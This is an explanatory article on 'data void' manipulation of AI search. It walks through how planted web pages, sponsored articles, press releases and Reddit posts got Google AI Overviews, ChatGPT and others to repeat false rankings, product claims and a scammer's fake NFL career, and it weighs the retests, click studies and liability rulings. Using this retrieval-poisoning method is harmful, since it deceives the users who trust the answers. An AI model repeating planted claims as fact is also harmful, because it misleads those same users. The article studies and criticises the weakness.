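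$$p^n = 0.05$$

With five answers out of five, the true rate could still be as low as 55%. With 20 out of 20, it would have to be at least 86%. (This assumes that the answers are independent, which repeated questions from one account may not be.)

The testers also had no set wording to follow. Germain told On Point that whether a warning about a joke appeared depended on "when or how you ask". A question such as "Who are the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs?" nearly repeats his title and presupposes that such a ranking exists. Asking whether technology journalists ever enter eating contests might have produced a more careful answer.

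Two checks made after the BBC article got conflicting results, which shows that a single answer can mislead. Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists can eat the most hot dogs, and the AI Overview replied that none were known for it. The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the trick still worked on AI Overviews late on 23 February. The wording, the date or the user's location could explain the difference, but one answer from each check is not enough to tell.

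A control page would have been most useful for finding out why the method worked. Germain could have published the same list on a new website with no connection to a journalist, or left out the real names. He could also have posted a false ranking on a subject with plenty of reliable coverage, such as the world's best professional hot dog eaters. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell how much the title, the ranked-list format, the website or the lack of competing coverage contributed to the result.

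Of these, the lack of competition is probably the most important. One Tildes reader objected that the article had "filled an information vacuum" that its author had created, and asked how much false material it would take to change an existing answer. The test didn't measure that. It showed that a page can supply an answer where none existed, which is different from displacing a correct one and presumably much easier. In their replies, Google and OpenAI made the related point that hardly anyone asks such questions.

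Germain also did not compare the AI answers with ordinary search results. Ray told the BBC that AI chatbots are much easier to trick than Google was two or three years earlier. She may be right, but an ordinary search engine would probably also have put the hot dog page first, as the only good match. Germain argues that someone who opens his website and sees him at the top of his own list can suspect bias, while an AI answer removes that context and the user may never open the link. That is plausible, but he did not test whether anyone believed the AI answers.

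The hot dog page also can't show that anyone uses the method to do harm. For that, Germain relied on the dozens of manipulated answers he had reviewed, including some on health and personal finance.

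## What the systems said once the hoax was public

Until the BBC published Germain's report on 18 February, his page was the only one about technology journalists and hot dogs. Within a week, a search could also find news stories, newsletters and blog posts, most of which explained that he had invented the contest. Several writers asked the AI systems the question again that week. The answers ranged from a flat denial that any such journalist existed to the original false ranking.

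### Retests in the first week

Google's AI Overview first told Gizmodo that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. After more questions, it described the hoax, saying "a recent study" had shown that fabricated blog posts could trick AI systems into naming a fictional champion. This was roughly right, but the "study" was a news article and the champion is a real person. The overview didn't name Germain or link to his page or the BBC report, so readers had no easy way to check the story.

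ChatGPT first gave its own ranking, labelled hypothetical. It put Kara Swisher first, followed by Casey Newton of Platformer and Nilay Patel of The Verge, with an honourable mention for Taylor Lorenz. Gizmodo pointed out that these are just the biggest names in technology reporting. When Gizmodo asked for real information, ChatGPT mentioned Germain's title but dismissed it as the product of "a single misleading or humorous source". It linked to his page, several follow-up articles and his Bluesky post about the experiment.

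On 23 February, the legal technology blog eDiscovery Today asked ChatGPT "Who are the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs?", nearly the title of the planted page. ChatGPT replied that there was no known ranking, called this a "tragically underreported KPI" (key performance indicator) and offered joking scouting reports on five journalists. Gemini did refer to Germain's article, but described it as a satirical report "designed to test AI search capabilities". That description is very unlikely to have come from the page, which stated that it was not satire.

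Late the same evening, The Donut was still getting the false claim from AI Overviews, so two Google products had handled the same page in opposite ways on the same day.

An answer from Grok appeared two days later in a comment under Schneier's blog post. It called Germain the "current reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion" and listed the next three places in his ranking, then explained that the championship didn't exist and that he had written the page to fool AI systems. Someone who read only the first sentence would still have thought Germain was the champion. The commenter was anonymous, so nobody can confirm the wording. If the quotation is accurate, Grok found Schneier's post less than four hours after it went up, because the answer listed his blog among the outlets covering the story.

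### Katie Notopoulos's rival claim

Katie Notopoulos, a veteran technology reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title for herself. Germain described the attempt to Scientific American. As he remembered it, she published an article that put her first and mentioned a later contest in Paris, but the AI still named him the reigning champion. (He couldn't recall whether the answer came from Google or ChatGPT.)

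Germain thought the main reason was that other sites had now repeated his claims. The BBC had done so, "even though it was saying it wasn't true", and so had a couple of blog posts. He said this gave him "a little bit of, like, search engine juice", meaning the standing a page gains in search rankings when other sites refer to it.

Articles exposing a hoax could help it because they repeat its wording. An article that debunks the ranking contains most of the same words as the ranking, including Germain's name, "hot dogs" and "tech journalists", so a retriever that matches words will score it highly whether it supports the claim or rejects it. Systems that pass separate passages to the model might even include the sentence with the claim and leave out the correction a few lines later.

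The pizza glue affair of 2024 was a precedent. In June of that year, Roytburg noted a report by The Verge that Google was still recommending glue on pizza, but now cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. She called this a "self-fulfilling feedback loop", in which journalists who wrote about the bad answer gave Google material for repeating it.

Notopoulos's failure is also slight evidence that an established claim is hard to displace, which Germain's test hadn't measured. Her page had to compete with his and everything written about it. His claim was false too, so accuracy can't be what protected it. But this was one attempt, and Germain acknowledged that it might have failed for other reasons, such as a search engine not having indexed her article yet.

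### Repair or news coverage

Gizmodo took the new answers as a sign that the people behind the models had caught on, and eDiscovery Today wrote that the companies "do seem to be able to recover quickly". Both inferred from the changed answers that the companies had fixed the problem, but a model that searches the web can also change its answer because the web has changed. Once a search returned articles calling the ranking a hoax, the model could summarise them without Google or OpenAI having to do anything.

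"Repair" could also mean two very different things. A company might block one claim, for instance by excluding Germain's page or switching off the AI Overview for those searches. Or it might make a general change, such as requiring a second independent source before an answer names anyone the best at something. These possibilities, and the effect of news coverage, lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Hot dog claim | Hula-hoop claim | New hoax on an untouched subject |
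|---|---|---|---|
| General repair | Disappears or comes with a warning | Disappears or comes with a warning | Usually fails |
| Block on one claim | Disappears | Continues | Works |
| News coverage | Answers begin to describe the hoax | Continues | Works until someone exposes it |

Coverage of the hoax best explains the answers that described it. Gemini's remark about testing AI search, Grok's account and the later answers that Gizmodo got all contain information that journalists and bloggers had published since 18 February. Grok's answer is especially useful evidence because it explained the hoax in detail even though Germain hadn't reported any result for Grok, so its developer, xAI, had no obvious complaint to act on.

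News coverage is a weaker explanation for the first answer Gizmodo got from Google. An AI Overview draws on search results, which by then should have included both the page and the articles about it, but this answer mentioned none of them. Google may have blocked the page, or the model may have discounted it. Germain had also noticed a change in Google's answer soon after he contacted the company. If that change came before 18 February, news coverage could not have caused it.

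Google may have blocked an embarrassing AI answer before. After the second round of glue stories in 2024, Roytburg reported that journalists at Fortune tried various searches about pizza, cheese and glue and got no AI Overview. She suggested Google might have adjusted its system, but Google told Fortune only that it was still refining when overviews appear. In the hot dog case, The Donut's result means any block was either incomplete or introduced after 23 February.

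ChatGPT seems to have taken the question as a joke and, without searching, made up a ranking from famous names. Gizmodo's request for real information would then have triggered a search that found Germain's page. ChatGPT could have given the same kind of answer before the BBC report whenever it didn't search, so its invented rankings may have nothing to do with either explanation.

The claim about hula-hooping traffic police is a better test than any of these answers because it is nearly a control. The BBC report exposed that claim too, but only in passing. Google's AI Overview was still repeating it when Kendra Pierre-Louis searched for it on the Scientific American podcast of 4 March.

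The survival of the less famous hoax is strong evidence against a general repair by that date, at least at Google. It also makes it unlikely that Google had simply pushed Germain's whole website down its rankings. It doesn't distinguish a block on the hot dog claim from the effect of news coverage, since the less famous hoax would be expected to survive either way.

The interview could have helped show whether coverage or work by Google changed the answers. Scientific American's transcript says that the officers don't exist, and it includes the words someone would use to search for them. If coverage was responsible, the hula-hoop answer should have begun to change once search engines indexed the transcript, without any work by Google. Repeating Pierre-Louis's search every few days for a month would have tested this with almost no effort.

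### The sandcastle hoax

The clearest way to test whether Google and OpenAI have fixed the general problem is to try a new hoax on a subject nobody has written about, because there is no coverage to correct the answer and no earlier complaint to prompt a block. Germain expected such a hoax to work. He told Scientific American that the companies had assured him they were already working on the problem, but that until they did "something more serious", listeners could do the same thing at home.

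In May, somebody used the same trick to get Google to tell people that an SEO specialist was good at building sandcastles, according to Germain's follow-up article for the BBC, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026). This was three months after the hot dog report and the week after Google amended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers.

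Versions of the article differ on who planted the claim. In one, the specialist planted it himself, and in another, Lily Ray planted it about a colleague. This matters because Ray suspected that Google and ChatGPT had begun to leave out companies that recommended themselves. Such a filter might catch a man who praises his own sandcastles, but it wouldn't be aimed at a page that praises someone else's. Ray later studied Google's answers to 100 "best" searches in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*.

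Either way, the result fits the view that coverage, perhaps with a block on the hot dog claim, had changed the earlier answers while the underlying weakness remained. It is still only one success. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a planted page on an empty subject used to work 90% of the time and that a repair had cut this to 30%. The strength of the evidence from one success is the ratio of the two probabilities:

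$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{no repair})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{repair})} = \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3$$

One success would therefore be three times as likely without the repair as with it, which is suggestive but far from proof. The evidence is weaker still because people are more likely to publicise a hoax that worked than one that failed. If ten people had tried something similar that week and nine had failed, the BBC's readers would have heard only about the tenth. The sandcastle hoax does, however, rule out a repair that stopped the method altogether.

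By then there were signs of partial fixes. Germain had noticed AI tools adding more labels to warn that an answer was uncertain. Other users had seen some ChatGPT and Claude responses that mentioned trying to root out spam. Ray saw Google advising people who asked about certain purchases to look at third-party reviews. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. Google's spokesperson described the policy amendment as a clarification but didn't respond to questions about the other changes.

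These signs fit a general fix better than a block on one claim, because they appeared in answers unrelated to hot dogs. They are also what one would expect from a change that makes false answers less common or less confident without preventing them. However, Germain and Ray were describing what they had noticed in everyday use and gave no counts.

A general fix would require chatbots to tell users where a claim comes from, and a test in August found at least one clear example of this. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard that asked chatbots how many people had signed an online petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. ChatGPT pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come "from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". In February, it had rarely mentioned that the hot dog ranking came from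 a single website.

The petition was probably an easier case, though. Chinese state media are well known, as is their interest in Taiwan, so a model can identify the problem from its training. A journalist's personal website has no such reputation. The only warning is that no other site reports the contest, so a system has to treat the absence of other sources as a reason for doubt.

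## The dispute over what the experiment showed

When Germain asked for comment in February, Google said that his examples were very uncommon searches, that data voids can lead to poor results, and that its ranking systems keep results "99% spam-free". OpenAI said that it acts against covert attempts to influence its tools and that ChatGPT links to its sources when it searches the web. Some readers dismissed the experiment because it looked to them like ordinary search spam, which is decades old.

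### Rare questions

Google's point about rarity is fair for the hot dog page. Hardly anyone would have asked the question if Germain hadn't written about it, and a company that handles billions of searches a day will always get some of them wrong.

Ray told the BBC that rare questions are the central issue. Google says 15% of the searches it sees each day are new, and AI encourages people to ask more specific things. Google's marketing supports her claim about specific questions. In a clip that On Point played in May, its head of search, Liz Reid, praised people for asking questions "in all their super specific and detailed glory". Her example was a request for a day's hiking with great views, dog-friendly trails and a lunch spot with convenient parking.

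The 15% is harder to interpret. A search can be new because nobody has typed those exact words before, even if its subject is familiar. Someone who asks how long to roast a 1.7 kg chicken at 185 degrees may well be the first, but many websites give roasting times. An old search can also fall into a data void, for instance when customers keep looking up a small company that few websites mention. So the figure is neither an estimate of how many searches fall into data voids nor an upper limit.

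Even a small share of such searches is a large number, though. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) puts Google's traffic at 8.5 billion searches a day, and 15% of that is about 1.3 billion. If one in a hundred of those (an illustrative figure) fell into a data void, that would be about 13 million searches a day. Most of them would turn up no planted page, because nobody has written one, so the 13 million would be opportunities for manipulation rather than false answers.

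The spam rate doesn't settle the question either, since it is an average over all results. Let *v* be the share of results that belong to data-void searches, *s_v* the share of spam among those results, and *s_c* the share among all the others. The overall spam rate is then

$$S = v\,s_v + (1 - v)\,s_c$$

Suppose that 1% of results come from data-void searches, and that half of those results are spam, compared with 0.5% of all other results. The overall spam rate would be 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 0.5%, or just under 1%. Google could then truthfully call its results 99% spam-free even though half the results for data-void searches were spam. If Google counts only the spam it detects, it also counts planted pages that pass for ordinary articles as clean.

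Google's remark about data voids explains the error but is a weak defence. As Xu and colleagues note, Google says that AI Overviews appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". If data voids produce poor results, a system that followed this rule should not have shown an overview about hot dogs. Google doesn't publish its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether the system failed to detect the void or rated Germain's page as good enough. Overviews appear most often on long, specific questions, which are also the most likely to be rare.

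A search that few people make can still matter a lot to the person or business it concerns. Hardly anyone searches for Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, but its customers do. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* describes the company's 2025 lawsuit, which alleges that customers cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe it had settled a case with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The state had never sued it. The suit blames Google's AI rather than a planted page, so it isn't an example of Germain's method, but if the allegations are right, a small business lost customers because of false answers to a rare search.

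Germain's own reply to Google was that he had found the same trick on subjects many people ask about, including health.

### Old spam in the company's voice

The readers who saw old-fashioned spam were right about the technique, since Germain's page got into the answers by matching a search, as spam always has. Critics such as Cooper Quintin, of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied that the presentation has changed because an AI answer gives the ranking in the company's voice, without the cues that a visitor to Germain's website would have had. Germain described this to Scientific American as "the company speaking to you instead of pointing you to a result".

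This reply assumes that people seldom open the sources an AI answer cites, and that they believe the answer more readily than they would a cited page. There is good evidence that they seldom open the sources, but the evidence on whether they believe the answer more readily is mixed.

### How often people click

Germain's BBC report said that people were 58% less likely to click on a link when an AI Overview appeared. The figure comes from *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (Law, 2026), which Ahrefs had published two weeks earlier, and it covers only clicks on the top-ranked ordinary result on desktop computers. Law compared 150,000 search terms that had an overview in December 2025 with 150,000 informational terms that had none, and looked up both groups' click rates from two years earlier, before overviews existed.

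| Search terms | December 2023 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Overview in 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |

Clicks fell sharply in both groups. Law therefore used the decline in the first group to predict what would have happened in the second without overviews, and compared that prediction with the actual rate:

$$1 - \frac{0.0157}{0.0726 \times \frac{0.0389}{0.0757}} \approx 0.58$$

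This assumes that both groups would otherwise have declined at the same pace, which may not be true, because Google chooses which searches get an overview. Law also mistakenly writes that Google now keeps 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could "historically" earn. The drop from the 2023 level was 78%, and the 58% is the part his method attributes to overviews.

A randomised experiment gives a better estimate of cause and effect. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February. For one group the extension silently removed AI Overviews from Google and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches where Google produced an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't, a drop of 38%.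 On searches without an overview the two groups clicked equally often, which suggests that the overviews themselves made the difference. (The later summary by Agarwal and Sen puts the drop at 39.8%.)

The BBC's figure is therefore too high for clicks in general, although the effect is real and large. Agarwal and Sen found the biggest losses among the top three results, so a study of the top result alone would probably find a steeper fall.

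Both studies mainly concern the ordinary links on the page, while Quintin's argument concerns whether people open the source of the answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. Working at the Pew Research Center, they recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google results pages, and later collected the same pages to see which had overviews. People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing an overview (26% compared with 16%).

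At those rates, if 1,000 people had seen the hot dog overview, about ten would have opened a page it cited. With ordinary results, about 150 would have opened something, probably Germain's page, since it would have been the obvious choice. That supports Quintin, but most people shown ordinary results wouldn't have clicked either. They would have seen the title "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs" next to Germain's web address. That is a weaker cue than his whole website, but still more than many AI answers include.

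(The study has some gaps. Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April, so some may have changed since the original search, and they counted at most three cited links per overview.)

Chatbot use is harder to measure because researchers can't watch it from the outside in the same way. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to use nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. The students still rarely looked at the references. ChatGPT had the highest click rate, at about 12%, yet most systems got satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few for a reliable percentage, but people doing an accuracy test are presumably more careful than people at home.

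Surveys suggest that chatbot users check sources more often. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as GIJN summarises it, found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* cites a figure of 4% from the same report, compared with 19% for search engines. The two figures are compatible because the 4% is a share of everyone surveyed, and only about 10% of people use chatbots for news each week. The 4% alone makes chatbot users look far more careless than they say they are, though people probably overstate how often they check.

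### Whether people believe the answers

A low click rate doesn't show that people are gullible, because someone who asks when a museum opens and gets the right time has no reason to visit another page. Agarwal and Sen found that removing the overviews didn't change how satisfied people were with their searches, so users noticed no harm from clicking less, though they might not notice a false answer.

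Li and Aral tested how much people trust AI search in a randomised experiment with 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions such as how often adults need vaccines. Everyone saw the same information, but it was presented to some as AI search and to others as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted it less when they thought it came from AI. That counts against Germain's claim, repeated in several interviews, that people find an answer more credible when it comes from an AI system.

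However, the result doesn't refute Quintin. Because the information was identical in both versions, nobody opened a website and discovered that the author had a stake in the claim. The critics worry about losing that experience, which could matter even if people distrust AI in general. The average also hides the fact that people who often used AI search trusted it more than those who rarely did. Similarly, 44% of chatbot users in the Reuters Institute survey trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

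OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT links to its sources looks weaker because Li and Aral also found that adding reference links made people trust an AI answer more. Broken or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, got much the same result by attaching random citations to a chatbot's answers. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found or because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check. A link can therefore make a false claim more convincing to the many readers who never open it.

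*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people who were checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents. It found that people who saw the relevant passages judged the tool's answers about as well as people who had the full text, while people who got an AI-written explanation caught fewer errors. Showing the passage is thus a good way to reveal that a model has misread its source. In the hot dog case, however, the link was genuine and Germain's passage would have matched the answer perfectly, so a reader would also have had to ask who wrote it.

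*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describes one person who searches Google for reputable sources that "echo what AI is saying" and another who checks the links when a task is consequential. These habits are sensible, but checking ChatGPT's ranking on Google could have backfired in this case. The searcher would have seen an AI Overview with the same names in the same order, which would have looked like independent confirmation even though both answers came from one page.

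No study cited here has directly tested whether people are more likely to believe a planted claim in an AI answer than on the page it came from. A fairly simple experiment could show one group Germain's page among ordinary search results and another group the AI answer, then ask both who the champion is and how sure they are. Until somebody runs it, the case for a new danger rests mainly on the loss of clicks.

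### Who is responsible for an AI answer

Germain saw one hopeful side to AI answers. Because "the company is talking to you directly", he told Scientific American, it might lose the protection from liability that US law gives internet companies for what their users post. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a company cannot count as the "publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider". As Reason explains, if someone defames a person on Facebook, the person who wrote the post is responsible and Meta is not.

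The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information. The question is whether a company becomes one when its model writes a paragraph based on somebody else's page. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) treats AI Overviews as a much clearer case than social media feeds, where lawyers have argued for years over whether choosing which posts to show makes a platform a publisher. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that the law's protection can extend to generative AI.

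A planted page is the most favourable kind of case for the companies. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* expects them to argue that a chatbot only "remixes" existing information, and says this defence should fail if the falsehood didn't exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. Germain had published his falsehood before the chatbots repeated it, which made him the other content provider, and Google's answers followed his wording almost exactly.

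Even so, the models sometimes added to the false claim. Gemini, for example, credited the ranking to "the reporting" on the championship. In *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar claims over errors that a company had allegedly introduced while processing public records. Lawfare notes that the court wanted judges to apply Section 230 to each piece of information separately. Under that approach, a judge might find that Section 230 protects Google from claims over the ranking but still hold it responsible for the words its model added.

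US courts have come close to the question without answering it. In March 2026 a court refused to apply Section 230 in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly helped write the fraudulent advertisements. The court dismissed the case in June because federal securities law overrode the claims, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. In *Suddeth*, another case against Meta that March, the plaintiffs had focused on how its algorithms spread content, and the court accepted the Section 230 defence. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), judges are becoming more reluctant to apply the law to generative AI at an early stage.

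The AI companies have avoided forcing a decision on whether Section 230 covers chatbot output. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely connected a radio host with embezzlement. OpenAI could have relied on Section 230, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that it didn't want to risk a bad precedent when it could win on ordinary defamation law. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to Quinn Emanuel, the court reasoned that no reasonable person could have taken the output as fact given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's work to reduce errors showed it had not been negligent.

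Google tried a similar defence against Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist who says that its AI invented sexual assault accusations and a criminal record for him. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his suit, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck hadn't adequately alleged financial damage, publication to other people or "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. It did not raise Section 230. Google also pointed to its warnings, but the judge wouldn't consider them before the parties had produced evidence of what users saw. The ruling doesn't decide whether Starbuck's allegations are true.

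A public figure defamed by a planted page would struggle to prove actual malice, because a company whose system was fooled doesn't know the claim is false. A complaint could make it harder for the company to say that the page misled it. Starbuck says he sent Google two legal notices before the answers he is suing over, and the judge accepted that the notices might help prove malice.

The Munich Regional Court went much further on 28 May 2026. It held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had falsely tied two publishers to scams, and set fines of up to €250,000 for each violation of its order, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had relied on rules that protect search engines as passive carriers of other people's content, as UTS (2026) explains. The court replied that an overview arranges and evaluates information in new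 wording, so it counts as Google's own statement.

Google also argued that users could open the links and check. The court rejected this too, reasoning that the overview made sense by itself and that whoever makes a statement isn't usually excused because others can disprove it. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) adds that the click studies support the court on this point. Google said in June that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final.

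The ruling might not fully apply to a planted page. In Munich the AI had mixed up the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked sources contained the accusation. The court reasoned that the victims had nobody else to sue, and that Google could at least have compared its statements with the websites behind them. Google would have found nothing wrong with the hot dog answer that way, because the answer matched its source. The victim of a planted page could also sue its author, if the author could be identified and brought before a court. The rest of the reasoning would still apply, since an overview is in Google's own words whether it repeats a false claim or invents one.

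Nobody had grounds to sue over the hot dog claim. The ranking flattered Germain, the real journalists below him had agreed to appear, and the hula-hooping officers don't exist. Defamation law also wouldn't do much for customers of a bad clinic that planted praise of itself, because it protects the reputation of the person described. They would need a different claim, probably under consumer protection law, and most likely against the clinic first.

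## Commercial and criminal uses

Germain's hot dog ranking was harmless, but his BBC report also described companies using the same method to sell things. In other cases from 2026, AI systems repeated a man's invented football career and a false report of a president's death. Both claims relied on data voids, because nobody else had written about the career or the death. Sellers use voids too, but on subjects that many people have written about, they can also buy space on websites that search engines already treat as reliable.

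### Cannabis gummies

In Germain's report, an AI Overview described one brand of cannabis gummies as free of side effects. The claim came from text written by the company behind the gummies. Cannabis products can cause drowsiness, anxiety and a fast heartbeat, and they interact with some medicines.

Many medical pages list these effects, so a general search about cannabis can find them. A search for reviews of one brand may not, because a medical page that contradicts the company probably doesn't mention the brand. In such a search, the brand name works like the invented word "Ulvexa". Many small companies are in this position because they write more about their own products than anyone else does.

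Germain gave Scientific American a similar example, in which an AI system's reviews of a medical product drew on a fake study that a company had put online. He didn't name the product, so this may be the same case. A fake study can contain statistics and quotations, which Aggarwal and colleagues found make a page more visible in AI answers.

These examples are good evidence that an AI system passed on a seller's claims as information. The evidence of harm is much weaker, because Germain didn't identify anyone who bought a product because of an AI answer or became ill from the product.

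### Paid space on trusted sites

The BBC's other two examples were searches for the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and for the best gold retirement accounts, which let Americans hold gold in their pension savings. Google's AI based its answers on press releases that companies had paid distribution services to publish, and on sponsored articles, which are advertisements that news sites run as articles.

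Thousands of pages compete for these searches, so a list on an unknown clinic's blog would have little chance of reaching the model. The same text published as a sponsored article on a news site benefits from that site's standing. If the system splits pages into passages, the word "sponsored" at the top of the article may not reach the model. The reader sees a link to the news site, which looks more independent than a link to the clinic.

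A distribution service can also place the same press release on many sites at once. A model that receives four copies has four sources that agree, but the same advertiser wrote them all. This can mislead any system that treats agreement between websites as a sign of truth.

A subject with many web pages can still count as a data void if the pages are bad enough, and searches for the "best" clinic or gold dealer may be close to that. Most of the competing pages probably also belong to sellers, including the lists that companies were already publishing to rank themselves.

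Paying for space makes more sense for some products than for others. Suppose that *n* people see the AI answer, a share *q* of them become customers because of it, and each brings the seller a profit *m*. A placement that costs *C* pays for itself when

$$n\,q\,m > C$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a placement costs $1,000 and one viewer in a thousand becomes a customer. A clinic that earns $1,000 per patient breaks even after 1,000 people see the answer, while a gummy company that earns $10 per customer needs 100,000 viewers. Expensive, one-off purchases such as surgery and retirement investments therefore justify the cost soonest, and a bad recommendation for these purchases can also do lasting damage.

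The BBC presented evidence about where the answers came from, but not about their effects. Germain didn't show that the clinics were bad or that the gold companies cheated anyone, and without the paid articles, a model might still have recommended some of the same clinics and companies.

Space on a trusted site can also be free, because AI systems rely on some sites that let anyone post. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* covers research in which a 13-word snippet on a site such as Reddit, Quora or Wikipedia could get AI agents to produce spam or scam content fairly consistently. A seller who can't afford to buy an article might therefore post a comment instead.

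### The false 49ers player

In August 2026 federal prosecutors charged two men, Daejon Love, 35, and Taylor Chan, 18, with wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon (2026), in *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged*, alleges that Love met women through dating apps and often claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers, a National Football League (NFL) team. At other times he allegedly claimed to be a rich property investor. He allegedly started relationships with many of the women and persuaded them to put money into nonexistent investments, while Chan posed as his financial adviser. Prosecutors say that the pair received about $1.3 million, and that the FBI has identified 26 victims and believes there are many more.

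No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. A grand jury later indicted Love for conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and he pleaded not guilty on 13 October, according to NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026). His trial is due to begin on 15 December 2026. The NFL and the 49ers both told investigators that they had never employed him, according to an FBI affidavit cited in Hong's *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (2026).

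Some of the women became suspicious and looked Love up online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes a court document in which investigators wrote that, because of his false social media posts, "search engines and artificial intelligence occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player." The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI.

That passage names neither Google nor AI Overviews. The link to Google comes from a video Love posted. Defector's *Daejon Love Will Go Down As A Scammer For The Ages* (2026) describes the video, which includes two screenshots of a Google AI result calling him a wide receiver for the 49ers. Love comments, "That's Google, that's not me, that's Google." He then pointed to an injured finger to explain why he wasn't playing, according to the media company REVOLT. Harrison Dupré's headline combines the two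 sources and attributes the claim about "poisoned" overviews to the FBI, which is more than the quoted passage supports.

It is also unclear whether Love meant to influence an AI system. REVOLT, drawing on the affidavit, reports that he spent more than $1,160 with a maker of custom football helmets, copied real players' videos and paid for followers. All of that would impress a woman who looked at his profile, with or without AI, so his posts may not have been planted pages in the strict sense. If the video is what it appears to be, his later use of the screenshots was clearly deliberate.

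Screenshots make even an unreliable error useful to a fraudster. Suppose that Google's AI gave the false answer only one time in ten. Someone who ran the search 20 times (and got independent answers) would have a good chance of seeing it at least once:

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

After that, a fraudster can show the one false answer to everyone and leave out the rest.

The $1.3 million is the alleged total for the scheme, and nobody has published an estimate of how much of it depended on AI answers. Prosecutors say the scheme began in February 2022, more than two years before Google launched AI Overviews to all US users, so the earliest victims can't have been misled by an AI Overview. Love also allegedly used fake bank balances and video calls with Chan. Still, the people who looked him up were already having doubts, and an AI answer that seemed to confirm his story could have kept them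 from leaving.

Thousands of web pages cover the 49ers, but there was a void around the name "Daejon Love" because only Love's own posts connected it with the team. Cassius' *Man Pretended To Be An NFL Star To Scam Women On Apps* adds that he claimed to have gone undrafted, which would explain why he wasn't on any list of NFL draft picks.

The 49ers' roster contradicted Daejon Love's story only by omitting his name. TMZ's *Woman Says Fake 49ers Player Daejon Love's Story Fell Apart Fast* (2026) reports that a woman exposed the story with a simple roster check. She knew that a roster lists the whole team, so a missing name meant he wasn't on it. But for a retrieval system, a roster without his name is a poor match for a search about him. To catch the lie, the system would have had to fetch the roster anyway and check whether his name was missing.

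This also suggests why an obscure name helps. Prosecutors say that Love sometimes called himself Jordan Love, the name of the Green Bay Packers' quarterback. A search for that name would return many pages about the quarterback.

### A fictional oil company

A company can get false credentials in much the same way. In ProPublica's *How Google And AI Nearly Made A Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (2026), the reporter Justin Elliott describes checking a Texas company called Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals shortly before publishing an investigation of the businessman who had incorporated it. Its website listed more than 850 employees and six oil storage hubs around the world, and Elliott briefly feared his team had missed a multinational business.

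The company is legally registered, but everything on the website appears fictional. Elliott and his colleagues found no trace of its executives elsewhere. None of its Texas phone numbers worked, and they were also listed online for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The site's code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder, inviting the user to request a missing feature "in your next prompt".

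Google's AI Overview nevertheless described the company as though it were real. When Elliott searched for an award that the company's website claimed it had won, the overview named Brownsville as a notable recent recipient. The award had almost no other coverage, so it was another data void, and the company's claim filled it.

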